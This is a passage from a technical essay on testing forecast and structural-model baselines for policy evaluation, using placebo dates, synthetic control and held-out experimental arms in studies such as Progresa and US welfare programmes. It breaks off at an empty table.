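A predictor that the policy changed can carry part of the policy's effect into the baseline, as the child-labour figures did in the school-subsidy example. If 2 kWh of the 5 kWh reduction comes from households buying more efficient air conditioners in response to the tariff, an analyst who uses air-conditioner data from after June as a predictor will report an effect of −3 kWh. Outdoor temperature is a safer predictor, because a tariff cannot change it.

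In all three cases, a model can predict very well up to June. Anticipation may show up in the data from before June, but an unrelated shock on 1 June will not, and a predictor such as air-conditioner ownership may be valid until the policy starts to affect it.

### Placebo dates

An analyst can rehearse the evaluation at a date when the policy could not yet have had an effect:

1. Choose a pretended start date, such as a year before the real one.
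2. Discard all data from after that date, then select and fit the model again.
3. Forecast as far ahead as the real evaluation does.
4. Average the observed outcomes minus the forecasts. A sound method should give a figure near zero.
5. Repeat with other dates.

A placebo-date test resembles rolling-origin evaluation, but the analyst looks at the average error rather than the average squared error. In the tariff example, if the forecasts that run 3 kWh too low had the same bias a year earlier, they would produce a placebo effect of 3 kWh with a very small standard error. The analyst would then detect a bias that was not apparent from the accuracy score.

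Botosaru and colleagues apply the method to laws that introduced no-fault divorce in American states. For 36 states with five years of data before each law, they fit a straight line or a curve to each state's female suicide rate and project it forward. The rate fell relative to the projections, but not by a statistically significant amount, which agrees with earlier findings based on control groups. When they pretended that the laws had started up to three years earlier, the placebo effects were also statistically insignificant.

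Each placebo forecast reaches one year ahead, while the estimated effects of the laws run to five years, so passing the test mainly supports the first-year estimates. The test can also miss a bias, because a statistically insignificant placebo effect is not necessarily small. If the standard error of a placebo effect is 2 and the true bias is 3, the usual 5% test will miss the bias about two-thirds of the time. It is more informative to report the range of biases that the placebo results do not rule out and compare it with the estimated effect.

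Placebo dates, like any other holdout, also become less reliable tests if the analyst uses them to choose between models. Even a placebo date not used for that choice tests only whether the method worked before the policy. Cerqua notes that success there does not guarantee that the method will keep working after the policy begins.

### Synthetic control and the danger of a close fit

Data from places without the policy can help account for shocks that hit everyone. The synthetic control method's baseline is a weighted average of untreated places. The analyst chooses non-negative weights that sum to one and bring the average as close as possible to the treated place's outcomes before the policy, then applies the same weights to the untreated places' later outcomes. Researchers have used other American states in this way to estimate the effect of California's tobacco-control programme.

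A close match before the policy is in-sample fit, because it is what the analyst chose the weights to achieve. Suppose that school attendance in a region is normally 70%, and that two other regions have steady rates of 60% and 80%. In the only year of data before a new policy, a mild flu season raises attendance in the treated region to 74%. Weights of 0.3 and 0.7 reproduce this figure exactly:

0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 80 = 74.

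Without the policy, attendance the next year would have been a normal 70%. The policy raises it to 74%, but the baseline is also 74%, so the analyst concludes that the policy did nothing. The fit was perfect because the weights had matched the flu season.

With 16 years of earlier data and similar random variation of about 4 points a year, the best weights match the region's average over those years, which is typically within 1 point of 70%. The fit is now worse, since the baseline misses most individual years by several points, but the baseline is much more accurate after the policy. If the analyst adds forty more regions, the fit may improve again only because some of them happened to have good and bad years at the same time as the treated region. Choosing the weights on the earlier pre-policy years and checking them on the later ones, as with a placebo date, helps detect this.

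Places that match in level can also react differently to a shock. Suppose a recession lowers attendance by 2 points in the 60% region and by 6 points in the 80% region, so an equal mix of the two falls by 4 points. If the treated region would have lost 8 points, the baseline is 4 points too high and the estimated effect is 4 points too low. A close fit is informative about this difference only if the years it covers include a recession.

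### Forecasts against experiments on electricity and water

A randomised experiment allows a more direct check. Researchers can set aside its control group, forecast what the treated group would have done without the treatment, and compare the resulting estimate of the treatment's effect with the experimental one.

Prest, Wichman and Palmer (2023), in *RCTs against The Machine*, did this for an experiment in Austin, Texas, that Burkhardt, Gillingham and Kopalle (2019) had analysed. Some households paid more for electricity during critical peak hours, and others received one of three kinds of information about their use. In the experiment, the higher price reduced peak use by 14%, and the information had no effect.

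Prest and colleagues trained three machine-learning methods on hourly data from before the experiment: random forests, XGBoost (which adds decision trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of those before it) and LASSO (a regression that drops or shrinks weak predictors). They used these methods to predict each household's later use without the treatment, then estimated how the prediction errors changed when the treatment began. With data from only the treated households, all three methods reproduced the experiment's finding that the price had an effect and the information did not. The null results are a useful test because a method that mistook seasonal changes for effects would probably have found an effect from the information too.

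Two of the researchers write in a summary for Resources for the Future, a research institute, that the three methods differed in predictive accuracy but replicated the experiment almost equally well. This fits the decomposition above, in which extra accuracy helps little once the average error is close to zero. When the researchers added comparison households from the same neighbourhood but outside the experiment, a standard regression comparing changes in the two groups also matched the benchmark, so machine learning offered little advantage.

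This was a favourable setting for forecasts. Colantoni points out that the treatment operated in three-hour windows and that the researchers had millions of hourly observations. Randomisation also helped, even though the forecasts did not use the control group. It meant that households had not entered the treatment because their electricity use was about to change, as a household might if it signed up for a new tariff before buying an electric car.

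Colantoni tried a harder case, with monthly data on 1,310 households in rural Costa Rica. Researchers had given a random two-thirds of them water-saving shower heads and taps in mid-2015. She fitted models to the treated households' water use from January 2013 to April 2015, along with household characteristics and the weather, and predicted their use until September 2016.

| Method | Estimated effect on monthly use (cubic metres) |
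|---|---|
| Randomised experiment | −2.13 |
| Forecasts from ordinary regression | −2.33 |
| Single interrupted time series (a projected trend) | −1.81 |
| Forecasts from XGBoost | −1.73 |

All three estimates without a control group have the right sign and roughly the right size, and ordinary regression came closer than the more flexible method. The XGBoost estimate also passed a formal test of equivalence to the experimental one, but the test was lenient. It allowed a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation in water use, or 1.6 cubic metres, which is three-quarters of the effect.

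Again, there was no large common shock for the forecasts to miss, since use in the control group did not change significantly after the installations. Colantoni could check this because she had data from a control group, which an evaluator of a universal policy would not have. Earlier evidence on projected trends is mixed. She found four earlier studies that compared an interrupted time series with a randomised trial, and in two of them, including the only one from social science, at least some of the estimates disagreed.

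### Energy upgrades in schools

The best-known use of machine learning for a forecast baseline has no experimental benchmark. In *Machine Learning from Schools about Energy Efficiency*, Burlig, Knittel and colleagues (2020) studied how much of the electricity savings projected by engineers materialised after Californian schools upgraded their lighting, heating and cooling.

A study described in a draft dated June 2018 covered 1,905 schools, 920 of which had an upgrade between 2008 and 2014. It fitted a separate LASSO model to each school's electricity use before its upgrade and forecast its use afterwards. It then analysed the forecast errors with a panel regression that used schools without upgrades as a comparison group. An error common to all schools, such as one caused by a statewide change in the school calendar, can therefore cancel.

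They supported their method with placebo tests and comparisons with ordinary panel regressions, which remove fixed differences between schools and common changes over time. In their October 2017 draft, the ordinary regressions did poorly on the placebo tests, while the forecasts showed no systematic bias. The forecast-based estimates also varied less across specifications and treatments of outliers. In the published version, they imply that schools achieved between 52% and 98% of the expected savings, compared with 12% to 86% for the ordinary regressions.

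The central estimate nevertheless changed a great deal between versions of the study, from 24% in October 2017 to 53% in June 2018, 78% in an April 2019 draft and 60% in the published article. This may be partly because the sample changed, from 2,094 schools and 6,971 upgrades in 2017 to 1,905 schools and 2,484 upgrades in 2018. The estimate also depends on how success is defined. In the 2017 draft, it is 24% when the researchers relate savings to projections school by school, but 55% when they compare average savings with average projections.

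Placebo tests cannot settle choices of this kind, because they check the forecast of what would have happened without the upgrade, not the figure the researchers compare the savings with. They also cannot rule out that schools made other renovations at the same time. Assigning upgrades at random could separate the effect of the upgrades from that of other renovations, unless the upgrades themselves led schools to renovate.

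### The job-training benchmark

Forecasting is harder when a programme's participants differ greatly from non-participants. In the 1970s, the National Supported Work Demonstration randomly assigned places in a programme of subsidised jobs and training for Americans who had great difficulty finding work. LaLonde (1986) replaced the experiment's control group with people from large household surveys and applied the usual statistical adjustments. Cerqua recounts that the resulting estimates were often far from the experimental one, sometimes had the wrong sign, and varied with the specification.

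Dehejia and Wahba (1999) matched participants with survey respondents who, judging by their characteristics, had been about as likely to join the programme, and came much closer to the experimental result than earlier researchers had. Smith and Todd (2005) showed that this success depended on the analyst's choice of participants and specification.

In a reanalysis, Cerqua uses forecasts to choose a comparison group whose predicted earnings without the programme are similar to participants'. That group's observed earnings serve as the baseline, so the baseline is not purely a forecast. However, any difference between the two groups' average forecast errors still distorts the estimated effect.

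Suppose participants and the comparison group have the same average forecast earnings, and participants would have earned $700 less than forecast without the programme. Using the forecast as the baseline would then understate the programme's effect by $700. If the comparison group also earned $500 less than forecast, perhaps because of a recession, using its observed earnings as the baseline would reduce the error to $200.

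Cerqua used 185 men from the programme and 15,992 men from a national survey, and made the predictions with TabPFN, a neural network already trained on millions of artificial prediction tasks. One version predicted earnings in 1978, after the programme, and its training data included the survey men's actual earnings that year. Another used only earlier data. It learned how earnings in 1974 predicted earnings in 1975, then projected one year beyond 1975.

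| How Cerqua formed the comparison group | Estimated effect on 1978 earnings |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | $1,794 |
| Matching on the probability of joining | $1,991 |
| Matching on predictions trained on 1978 earnings | $1,651 |
| Weighting on predictions trained on 1978 earnings | $1,423 |
| Matching on predictions from earlier data only | $1,135 |
| Weighting on predictions from earlier data only | $685 |

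The model trained only on earlier data gave the worst predictions, although it had the better score on held-out data. It explained 76% of the variation in 1975 earnings among held-out survey men, while the model for 1978 explained 48% of the variation in that year's earnings. The scores are for different years, so they do not rank the two models on a common task, but they illustrate that a high score guarantees little when the task changes. The 76% is for predictions one year ahead for survey men, whereas the evaluation required predictions three years ahead for much poorer men. Cerqua attributes the weak results partly to this mismatch and expects a longer earnings history to help.

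Similarity in recorded characteristics was no better a guide to the accuracy of the estimate. Matching on the probability of joining the programme made the two groups far more alike in age, schooling and past earnings than matching on predicted 1978 earnings did, but its estimate was slightly further from the benchmark.

The benchmark is too imprecise to rank the methods firmly. Its standard error is $670, so a 95% interval runs from about $480 to $3,110 and includes every estimate in the table. The comparison is somewhat more informative than the interval implies, because all the estimates use the same 185 participants and so share the chance variation in those men's earnings. Cerqua presents the exercise as a proof of concept.

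### Scoring predictions when some people were treated

An analyst may also lack clean data from before the policy. For example, doctors may want to know a patient's risk of heart disease without statins, but many of the patients in their records started taking them. Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson (2025) show in *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models* that the wrong model can then score better on an ordinary holdout test.

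Suppose every patient would have a 20% risk of a heart attack without statins, statins halve the risk, and half the patients take them. The observed rate is then 15%. A model that predicts 20% for everyone is right about the risk without statins, but a model that predicts 15% has the lower squared error on held-out patients (0.1275 against 0.13). Testing on more held-out patients from the same clinics would not correct this ranking.

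If doctors prescribe statins to patients at higher risk, those who remain untreated are healthier than average, so scoring the models on untreated patients alone can misstate their accuracy for the whole population. Boyer and colleagues correct for this by weighting each untreated patient by one divided by the probability that a similar patient goes untreated. If three-quarters of older patients take statins, each untreated older patient counts as four. In their simulation, a model fitted to everyone's outcomes had a mean squared error of 2.9 on an ordinary holdout, and a model designed to predict untreated outcomes had an error of 5.5. Their true errors for untreated outcomes were 3.6 and 1.0, and the weighted scores recovered both.

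They then applied the method to an American study of heart disease with 4,149 eligible participants. On the ordinary holdout, the conventional model had a slightly lower error (0.069) than the model designed to predict risk without statins (0.072). A corrected score, which combines weighting with a model of the outcome, reversed the order, with errors of 0.090 for the conventional model and 0.087 for the other. That difference is small beside standard errors of about 0.005. But all the corrected scores were higher than the ordinary ones, which suggests that both models predict risk without statins less accurately than the ordinary holdout implied.

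The same problem arises when an analyst tests a baseline on towns where some residents already receive a benefit. The correction requires data on everything that affects both the outcome and who receives the benefit, and every type of person must include some who did not receive it. Boyer and colleagues' alternative corrections gave noticeably different scores for the heart-disease models, which they take as a sign that at least one of the models used to make the corrections was wrong.

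## Structural models tested on experiments kept out of estimation

Randomised experiments can also test simulated baselines. A researcher estimates a structural model on one arm of an experiment, uses it to predict outcomes in the other arm, and compares the predictions with the actual outcomes.

### The withheld-arm design

For a school subsidy assigned at random, the test works as follows:

1. Set aside the outcomes of the subsidised families.
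2. Estimate the model on the control families.
3. Take the subsidised families' characteristics, and solve the model for their choices with the subsidy and without it.
4. Subtract one simulation from the other to get the predicted effect.
5. Compare it with the experimental effect, which is the difference in average attendance between the two arms.

A researcher can also estimate the model on subsidised families and predict the control group. This is closer to simulating a no-intervention baseline for a policy already in force.

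A random holdout is a much easier test than a held-out subsidised arm. If 70% of control children attend school, a forecaster can predict attendance among a held-out tenth of them by repeating that figure, without knowing anything about how families respond to money. The same forecast fails in the subsidised arm if the subsidy works. Randomisation gives both arms the same mix of preferences and abilities, apart from chance differences. Todd and Wolpin point out in the 2023 version of their survey that a failed forecast therefore shows a problem with the model. By contrast, a model estimated in one region may fail in another because the people are different.

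Researchers can score either the level of the outcome or the effect of the policy, and the choice matters. Let M₁ and M₀ be predicted attendance with and without the subsidy, and let Y₁ and Y₀ be actual attendance in the two arms. The error in the predicted effect is

(M₁ − M₀) − (Y₁ − Y₀) = (M₁ − Y₁) − (M₀ − Y₀).

A model can predict attendance in the withheld arm perfectly and still get the effect wrong. Suppose it correctly predicts 74% attendance with the subsidy but simulates 64% without it, while 70% of the control group actually attended. It then predicts an effect of 10 percentage points, when the experimental effect is 4.

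### Rent subsidies in Pittsburgh and Phoenix

Todd and Wolpin credit David Wise with the first test of this kind. In 1985, he estimated a model of housing demand on an experiment's control group, then used it to forecast the effect of a rent subsidy on the treatment group. Venti and Wise (1982) had already reported a similar exercise in *Moving and Housing Expenditure*, which studied low-income renters in Pittsburgh and Phoenix. Some of these families could receive a monthly payment if they spent at least a set amount on rent, which often meant moving to a more expensive home.

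In their model, a family moves if it would gain more than it would lose, counting the loss of a familiar neighbourhood. They estimated the model on 655 control families and found that the average family would give up $60 a month to avoid moving. They then used the model to predict the choices of families who were offered the payment.

| | Pittsburgh, predicted | Pittsburgh, observed | Phoenix, predicted | Phoenix, observed |
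|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average monthly rent | $118 | $120 | $141 | $147 |
| Families who moved | 39% | 41% | 54% | 65% |
| Families who met the minimum rent | 53% | 59% | 50% | 58% |

The predictions of average rent were close, but they are predictions of levels, and a forecast that ignored the subsidy might have come close too. Venti and Wise estimate that typical plans of this type would raise rents by only 10 to 30 cents for each dollar paid out, and control families moved almost as often as subsidised ones.

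In both cities, the model predicted too few moves and too few families meeting the minimum rent. Venti and Wise attribute much of the discrepancy to the experiment. Families who knew they would not move were apparently less likely to enrol and more likely to drop out, so those who remained were unusually willing to move. Venti and Wise suggest that the model may be more reliable than the experiment in this case. Their explanation fits the direction of the errors, but it also weakens the test, because agreement between the model and the experiment is less persuasive if a modeller can blame the experiment when they disagree.

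They also re-estimated the model on 527 families from the treatment groups. If the parameters are structural, they should be the same for control and treated families. The estimated rise in rent for each 1% rise in income was 0.26% among control families and 0.30% among treated families. The estimated costs of moving were also similar, but they were too imprecise to rule out a sizeable difference.

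### Progresa

Todd and Wolpin estimated their Progresa model on landless households, using control families in 1997 and 1998 and treatment families in 1997, before payments began. They withheld the choices of subsidised families in autumn 1998. They published the study in 2006 as *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico*. The following results for children aged 12 to 15 come from the 2003 version, except for the simulated attendance without the subsidy, which is calculated from that version's other figures.

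| | Girls | Boys |
|---|---|---|
| Attendance with the subsidy, observed | 74.4% | 76.3% |
| Attendance with the subsidy, predicted | 74.9% | 77.1% |
| Attendance without the subsidy, control group | 66.5% | 72.5% |
| Attendance without the subsidy, simulated for the treatment group | 63.2% | 65.0% |
| Experimental effect | 7.9 points | 3.8 points |
| Effect predicted by the model | 11.7 points | 12.1 points |

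The model predicted attendance with the subsidy to within one percentage point for both sexes, but its simulated attendance without the subsidy was too low, especially for boys. If the programme had reached every village, an analyst using this simulation as the baseline would have concluded that the subsidy raised boys' attendance by about 11 percentage points, three times the experimental estimate.

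The conclusion for girls depends on how one calculates the experimental effect. Attendance in the treatment villages rose by 11.5 points between 1997 and 1998, and by 10.3 points more than in the control villages. The model's prediction of 11.7 points is close to both. For boys, the corresponding increases were 6.8 and 3.1 points, so the model overpredicted by any of these measures. Todd and Wolpin report smaller discrepancies because they subtract actual rather than simulated attendance without the subsidy from predicted attendance with it. This gives predicted effects of 6.4 to 10.1 points for girls and 7.7 to 10.8 for boys. They acknowledge that the forecasts were less accurate for boys.

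The experimental estimates are also noisy. The 1998 comparison includes 223 treated girls and 176 control girls. Even if their decisions were independent, a 95% interval for the effect would run from about −1 to 17 points, so almost any plausible prediction would have passed. For boys the interval runs from about −4.5 to 12, and the model's prediction is at the edge of it. If a model overstated the effect on boys by 8 points, a standard 5% test would reject it only about half the time. The model's failure for boys may be partly due to chance. When Todd and Wolpin included families with land, the experimental effects for boys were larger and similar to those for girls.

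The model's worst predictions were for children aged 13 to 15 who had finished grade 6 but were behind in school. It overpredicted their attendance with the subsidy by 7.2 points for girls and 8.4 for boys. These children matter for policy because they were at the stage where the subsidy was largest and many dropped out, but the subsidised group included only 66 such girls and 96 such boys. At ages 6 to 11, about 97% of control children attended without the subsidy, so an accurate prediction for that age group provides little evidence about how families respond to money.

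Todd and Wolpin report that Leite, Narayan and Skoufias (2015) used a simpler, static model, in which parents decide about each child separately, and that it reliably predicted experimental results for both Progresa and a programme in Ecuador. In Todd and Wolpin's own model, parents are forward-looking and also decide how many children to have. If a model without these features can pass a similar test, passing is weak evidence that the features are right, but simulations of Progresa's long-run effects depend on them.

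### Job search, teachers and housing vouchers

Todd and Wolpin's survey also describes a test by Lise, Seitz and Smith (2003) using the Canadian Self-Sufficiency Project, which offered welfare recipients an earnings supplement for up to three years if they found full-time work within twelve months. Using data on 3,346 single women, they fitted a job-search model to the control group. In British Columbia, the model's predictions of how quickly the treatment group would leave welfare for work matched the experiment very well. In New Brunswick, the model predicted more moves into work than occurred. When they refitted the model with the treatment group included, the parameter values changed for New Brunswick but not for British Columbia. To match the New Brunswick data, the model's job-search cost had to be higher there.

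Duflo, Hanna and Ryan (2012) worked in the reverse direction. In 60 schools chosen at random from a group of 120 in rural India, teachers proved their attendance with photographs from a tamper-proof camera. They received a base salary for attending 20 days a month, with 5% added for each extra day and 5% deducted for each missing day, up to ten missing days. Teachers in the other schools received the base salary regardless of attendance, although they could be fired for excessive absence.

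The researchers estimated their model on the teachers with incentives and used the control group to choose between versions of it. The treated group was the better source of estimates because the treatment combined new pay with camera monitoring, which control teachers had not experienced. Two versions had similar accuracy in the test. The researchers then used the model to find a pay scheme that would achieve the same attendance for 22% less. Because they had used the control group to select the model, its accuracy on that group probably overstates how well it would predict new data.

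In an experiment with three arms, researchers can use one treatment for estimation and another for validation. Galiani, Murphy and Pantano (2015) did this with 541 Boston households from Moving to Opportunity, an American housing voucher experiment. One group received vouchers valid only in low-poverty areas, another received vouchers valid anywhere, and a control group received none. The researchers estimated a model of neighbourhood choice on the control and restricted-voucher groups, then successfully predicted the choices of the unrestricted group.

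Using a treated group for estimation also helped with the common problem of endogenous rents. Attractive neighbourhoods cost more for reasons researchers cannot fully observe, but the vouchers changed what families paid for reasons unrelated to the neighbourhood. Galiani and Pantano recommend that researchers make this division wherever possible, reserving some of the credible variation for identifying a model and some for validating it.

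### A model that fitted well and predicted badly

Choi (2012), in *Evaluating a Structural Model of Labor Supply and Welfare Participation*, tested a type of model that economists often use to simulate tax and welfare reforms. In the model, a single adult chooses how many hours to work and whether to claim welfare, weighing income against leisure and any dislike of claiming. In the 1990s, experiments in Minnesota and Vermont reduced the benefits claimants lost for each dollar they earned, from a dollar to about 62 cents in Minnesota and 75 cents in Vermont.

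Choi estimated six versions of the model on Minnesota's control group. The versions that included fixed costs of working, such as travel, predicted that group's work and welfare claims accurately. But when she applied the six versions to Minnesota's treatment group, they all did poorly:

- They underpredicted the rise in welfare participation by 45% to 79%.
- In the experiment, hours of work fell. The models predicted a smaller fall or even a rise.
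- They underpredicted the rise in net government costs by 31% to 93%. For every $100 of extra cost, the predictions ranged from $7 to $69.

The versions with the best in-sample fit were no better at predicting these effects, and sometimes worse. They would very probably have passed a test on a random holdout from the control group, because they matched that group so closely.

Choi then applied the Minnesota parameters to Vermont. The experiment there found no change in welfare participation or net government costs, but five of the six versions of the model predicted increases. The failure in Vermont is harder to interpret because people in the two states may have different preferences, an explanation that randomisation rules out in Minnesota.

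### Machine learning on Progresa

Chen (2018), in *Evaluating Conditional Cash Transfer Policies with Machine Learning Methods*, compared how well five machine-learning algorithms and Todd and Wolpin's structural model predicted attendance among eight groups of subsidised children, defined by age, sex and progress at school. Each algorithm had a smaller average error than the structural model. The largest error by any algorithm was 6.7 points, compared with 8.4 for the structural model. Chen concludes that the Lucas critique has little force for this policy.

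The comparison provides only limited support for that conclusion, because Chen scored predictions of attendance rates, not of the subsidy's effects. The results for boys show that a method can accurately predict attendance with the subsidy and still misjudge the subsidy's effect. The ranking of the methods also varies by group. The algorithms tended to do better for children aged 6 to 11, almost all of whom attend school, and for the two small groups where the structural model had done worst. The structural model tended to do better for the four groups in between, which include all girls and all boys aged 12 to 15.

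A method trained only on unsubsidised families has to predict attendance under a subsidy that none of them received, as the structural model does. If the training data include subsidised children, the method can estimate their attendance directly. Accurate predictions would therefore be evidence against the Lucas critique only if the training data excluded subsidised children.

Chen also used each method to simulate families' incomes, pregnancies and schooling from marriage onwards. The structural model's predicted attendance rates were within 10 percentage points of the actual rates, but some of the machine learning algorithms were off by as much as 30. The algorithms had to predict each family's later income from the little information available at marriage, and errors accumulated. Chen suggests that machine learning predicts better when data are plentiful, and that structural models give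 more sensible predictions when data are scarce.

### Judging a model by the decisions it recommends

A government may care less about the size of a prediction error than about whether it leads to a bad decision. *Evaluating Ex Ante Counterfactual Predictions Using Ex Post Causal Inference* (Gechter, Samii and colleagues, 2019) compares prediction methods by the policies they lead to. Each method predicts a treatment's effect on different types of people, and the resulting policy treats those whose predicted benefit exceeds the cost. An experiment then shows how much better or worse off people would have been under each policy.

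Suppose a school subsidy is worth its cost if it raises attendance by at least 5 points, and its true effect is 12 points for girls and 4 for boys.

| | Predicted effect for girls | Predicted effect for boys | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First method | 6 points | 0 points | Pay for girls only |
| Second method | 11 points | 6 points | Pay for both |

The second method has much smaller errors, but the first makes the right recommendation, because paying for boys costs the equivalent of 5 points of attendance and raises attendance by only 4. The methods differ in value only where their recommendations differ, whatever the size of their errors.

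Gechter and colleagues applied this idea to cash transfers in Morocco. They used four methods to make recommendations from Progresa's experimental results in Mexico and data on Moroccan children without the programme, then judged those recommendations using a randomised experiment in Morocco. The first method assumed the programme would have the same effect in Morocco as on Mexican children of the same age and sex. The second used a generalised random forest, a machine-learning method, to find more detailed differences between children. The other two were a flexible static structural model and a dynamic model based on work by Attanasio, Meghir and Santiago.

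The simple extrapolation by age and sex and the dynamic structural model did best, although they made fairly different recommendations. The random forest seems to have found patterns peculiar to Mexico, and the flexible structural model seems to have overfitted. Gechter and colleagues call these results preliminary because they used only one pair of countries from the seven settings for which they had data. Still, the results show that a crude summary of an experiment elsewhere can predict outcomes in a new place as usefully as a model based on theory.

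### What the control group cannot reveal

Researchers cannot identify the stigma of accepting a benefit from data on people who were never offered it, but Todd and Wolpin explain how they can from data on people who were. If dislike of claiming is the only reason to refuse a benefit worth $100 a month, and 30% of eligible people refuse it, then those 30% must dislike claiming it more than they value the $100. But if the survey has wrongly recorded some ineligible people as eligible, the researcher will mistake their failure to claim for stigma.

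The control group can sometimes provide evidence about the stigma of claiming benefits. In Choi's study, people in the control group could claim under the old rules, and some who were eligible did not, so she could estimate the stigma without using the treatment group. Her predictions still failed, which shows that a model can go wrong even when the control data contain evidence about stigma.

Attanasio, Meghir and Santiago (2010), in *Education Choices in Mexico*, used both arms of the Progresa experiment to estimate their model. This let them relax Todd and Wolpin's assumption that parents value subsidy money and a child's wages alike, but it left no arm for testing the estimated model. The flexibility may also have been less useful than it seemed. Wolpin later pointed out that their model was observationally equivalent to one in which the programme had no direct effect on how families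 felt about school, so they had not needed both arms. A researcher can test a model on held-out data and still use all the data in the final estimate by re-estimating the model after the test, as in Schorfheide and Wolpin's arrangement.

Another study of Progresa, this time in cities, found a change in behaviour that earlier data would not have suggested. Angelucci and Attanasio (2013) compared treated places with similar untreated ones. Among families without the programme, those with larger budgets spent a smaller share on food, so a standard demand model predicted that the transfers would reduce that share. Instead, it rose. Angelucci and Attanasio suggest that paying the transfers to women gave them more say over household spending. Among households headed by single women, where the payments could not shift power between spouses, the relationship between spending and food did not change.

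The control group must also be unaffected by the programme. If control families in Progresa expected to join later, they might have kept their children in school in anticipation, and a model estimated on them would have overstated attendance without a subsidy. Todd and Wolpin argue that this was not a serious problem, because officials took care not to tell the families about the programme and the model fitted their behaviour about equally well in 1997 and 1998. Attanasio and colleagues found mixed evidence of anticipation.

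### One tested policy and many untested ones

An experiment usually tests only one of the many policies that a structural model can simulate. Suppose attendance is 70% without a subsidy and 78% with it. Two models might both predict these rates correctly but disagree about the effect of doubling the subsidy. One might predict 86% attendance, because each extra peso raises attendance by the same amount. The other might predict 79%, because most of the remaining families would not send their children to school for any likely subsidy.

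Todd and Wolpin's model predicts that girls' average schooling would rise by 0.27 years with half the Progresa subsidy, 0.54 years with the full subsidy and 1.01 years with twice the subsidy. The experiment used only one payment schedule, so it cannot directly test the predictions for half or twice the subsidy. Payments did vary by grade, and those in grade 9 were more than three times those in grade 3. But older children also earn higher wages and are more likely to leave school, so comparing grades does not isolate the effect of changing a given child's payment.

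Predictions for some untested policies also depend on parts of the model that the experiment barely tests. Todd and Wolpin simulated a bonus of 30,000 pesos for finishing grade 9, and their model predicts that the share of children who finish would rise by about ten percentage points. This prediction assumes that parents plan years ahead. Progresa paid families while their children attended, so parents who thought only about the present would also respond to it. A model of short-sighted parents might therefore predict the experiment's results just as well but predict almost no response to the bonus until the final year.

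Agreement between different models can be somewhat reassuring. Todd and Wolpin found that moving money from the early grades to grades 6 to 9 would increase average schooling without changing the total cost, since most young children attend school anyway. Attanasio and colleagues also found a large benefit from such a shift, using a different model and different estimation data.

A large programme can also have different effects from a trial because it changes wages and prices. If a national subsidy takes many children out of work, employers may raise wages for those who remain, which gives families a reason to take children out of school. Todd and Wolpin simulated the subsidy with a 25% rise in children's wages. The gain in average schooling fell to 85% of its original size for girls and 69% for boys. They chose the 25% figure for illustration because their model does not include employers'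 demand for child labour.

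## Structural models tested on places and periods with a different policy

Governments often run the same programme on very different terms in different places, and researchers can use these differences as a substitute for a trial. Keane and Wolpin (2007) did this with American states' welfare programmes in *Exploring the Usefulness of a Nonrandom Holdout Sample for Model Validation*. The figures below come from the 2005 working paper.

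### Five states and Texas

The programme was Aid to Families with Dependent Children, which mainly supported single mothers. Between 1967 and 1990, a mother with one child and no earnings could receive an average of $654 a month in Michigan, including food stamps, at 1987 prices. The figure was $589 in California, $574 in New York, $489 in Ohio, $480 in North Carolina and $377 in Texas. Keane and Wolpin estimated their models on young women in the first five states and then predicted the choices of women in Texas. Women in Texas made quite different choices from those in the other five states. For example, welfare receipt among black women peaked at about 30% in the five states and about 10% in Texas.

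In their main model, a woman chooses every six months among up to 36 combinations of schooling, part-time or full-time work, marriage, pregnancy and welfare. She picks the combination k with the highest value of

uₖ(s) + 0.93 E[V(s′)],

where s is her present situation, including her age, schooling, work experience, children and the benefit rules in her state. The first term is the satisfaction she gets from the choice now, and the second is the expected value of her situation six months later, s′, with slightly less weight. Experience raises her later wages, so a job can be worth taking even if welfare pays as much today. She also forecasts future benefits from their past pattern in her state, so she may respond differently to a lasting cut and a temporary one.

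For comparison, Keane and Wolpin estimated four multinomial logits, which relate the probability of each choice to a woman's circumstances without solving a decision problem. The logits cover only work, school, pregnancy and welfare. Two include the current benefit for a mother with one child, and the other two include the five numbers that describe the whole benefit schedule. In each pair, one logit has a separate constant for each state (state effects), and the other replaces those constants with the state's average benefits from 1967 to 1990.

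The first table gives typical errors (root-mean-square errors across ages, in percentage points) for the share of women on welfare.

| Model | White, five states | Black, five states | Hispanic, five states | White, Texas | Black, Texas | Hispanic, Texas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One benefit, state effects | 1.1 | 3.0 | 4.4 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| One benefit, state averages | 1.2 | 2.8 | 5.2 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
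| Full schedule, state effects | 1.2 | 2.7 | 4.9 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Full schedule, state averages | 1.1 | 2.6 | 5.0 | 81.5 | 84.4 | 84.2 |
| Dynamic model | 1.4 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 6.3 | 1.9 |

The second gives the errors for the share of women working.

| Model | White, five states | Black, five states | Hispanic, five states | White, Texas | Black, Texas | Hispanic, Texas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
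| One benefit, state effects | 5.4 | 3.5 | 6.7 | 6.8 | 5.9 | 5.0 |
| One benefit, state averages | 5.1 | 3.0 | 7.1 | 9.3 | 5.4 | 6.2 |
| Full schedule, state effects | 4.9 | 3.4 | 5.9 | 6.8 | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| Full schedule, state averages | 4.8 | 3.2 | 6.4 | 25.5 | 21.5 | 16.9 |
| Dynamic model | 4.6 | 6.6 | 4.8 | 7.7 | 6.5 | 9.2 |

No model is clearly the best in the five states. The logit with the full schedule and state averages fits as well as the others there, and a standard significance test favours including the extra benefit measures. In Texas, however, this logit predicts that more than 80% of women would be on welfare, when the actual average was about 6% or less in each group. Keane and Wolpin conclude that the holdout can detect overfitting that such a test misses.

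The small number of states probably explains the failure. With five average benefit measures, the logit can match any differences among five states, whether or not benefits caused them, so its prediction for a sixth state is close to arbitrary.

The logits with state effects have the lowest errors in Texas overall, but they were partly fitted to the Texas data. The constant for Texas can't be estimated from the other states' data, so Keane and Wolpin estimated it from the Texas data, keeping all the other parameters fixed. The held-out outcomes therefore set the average level of each choice, and the logits forecast only the pattern around those averages.

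The dynamic model did about as well as the one-benefit logit with state averages, which had no such help. The logit was closer to the actual figures in 7 of the 12 comparisons, which covered four outcomes for three groups of women. The dynamic model fell furthest behind this logit in predicting welfare use among black women. It predicted that 17.7% of those in their late twenties in Texas would be on welfare, but 7.3% were.

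### An accurate forecast and an implausible policy effect

Keane and Wolpin then used the models to predict what would happen if the other five states adopted Texas's benefits. These are the results for women aged 22 to 25, with both logits using the single benefit measure.

| | Logit with state effects | Logit with state averages | Dynamic model |
|---|---|---|---|
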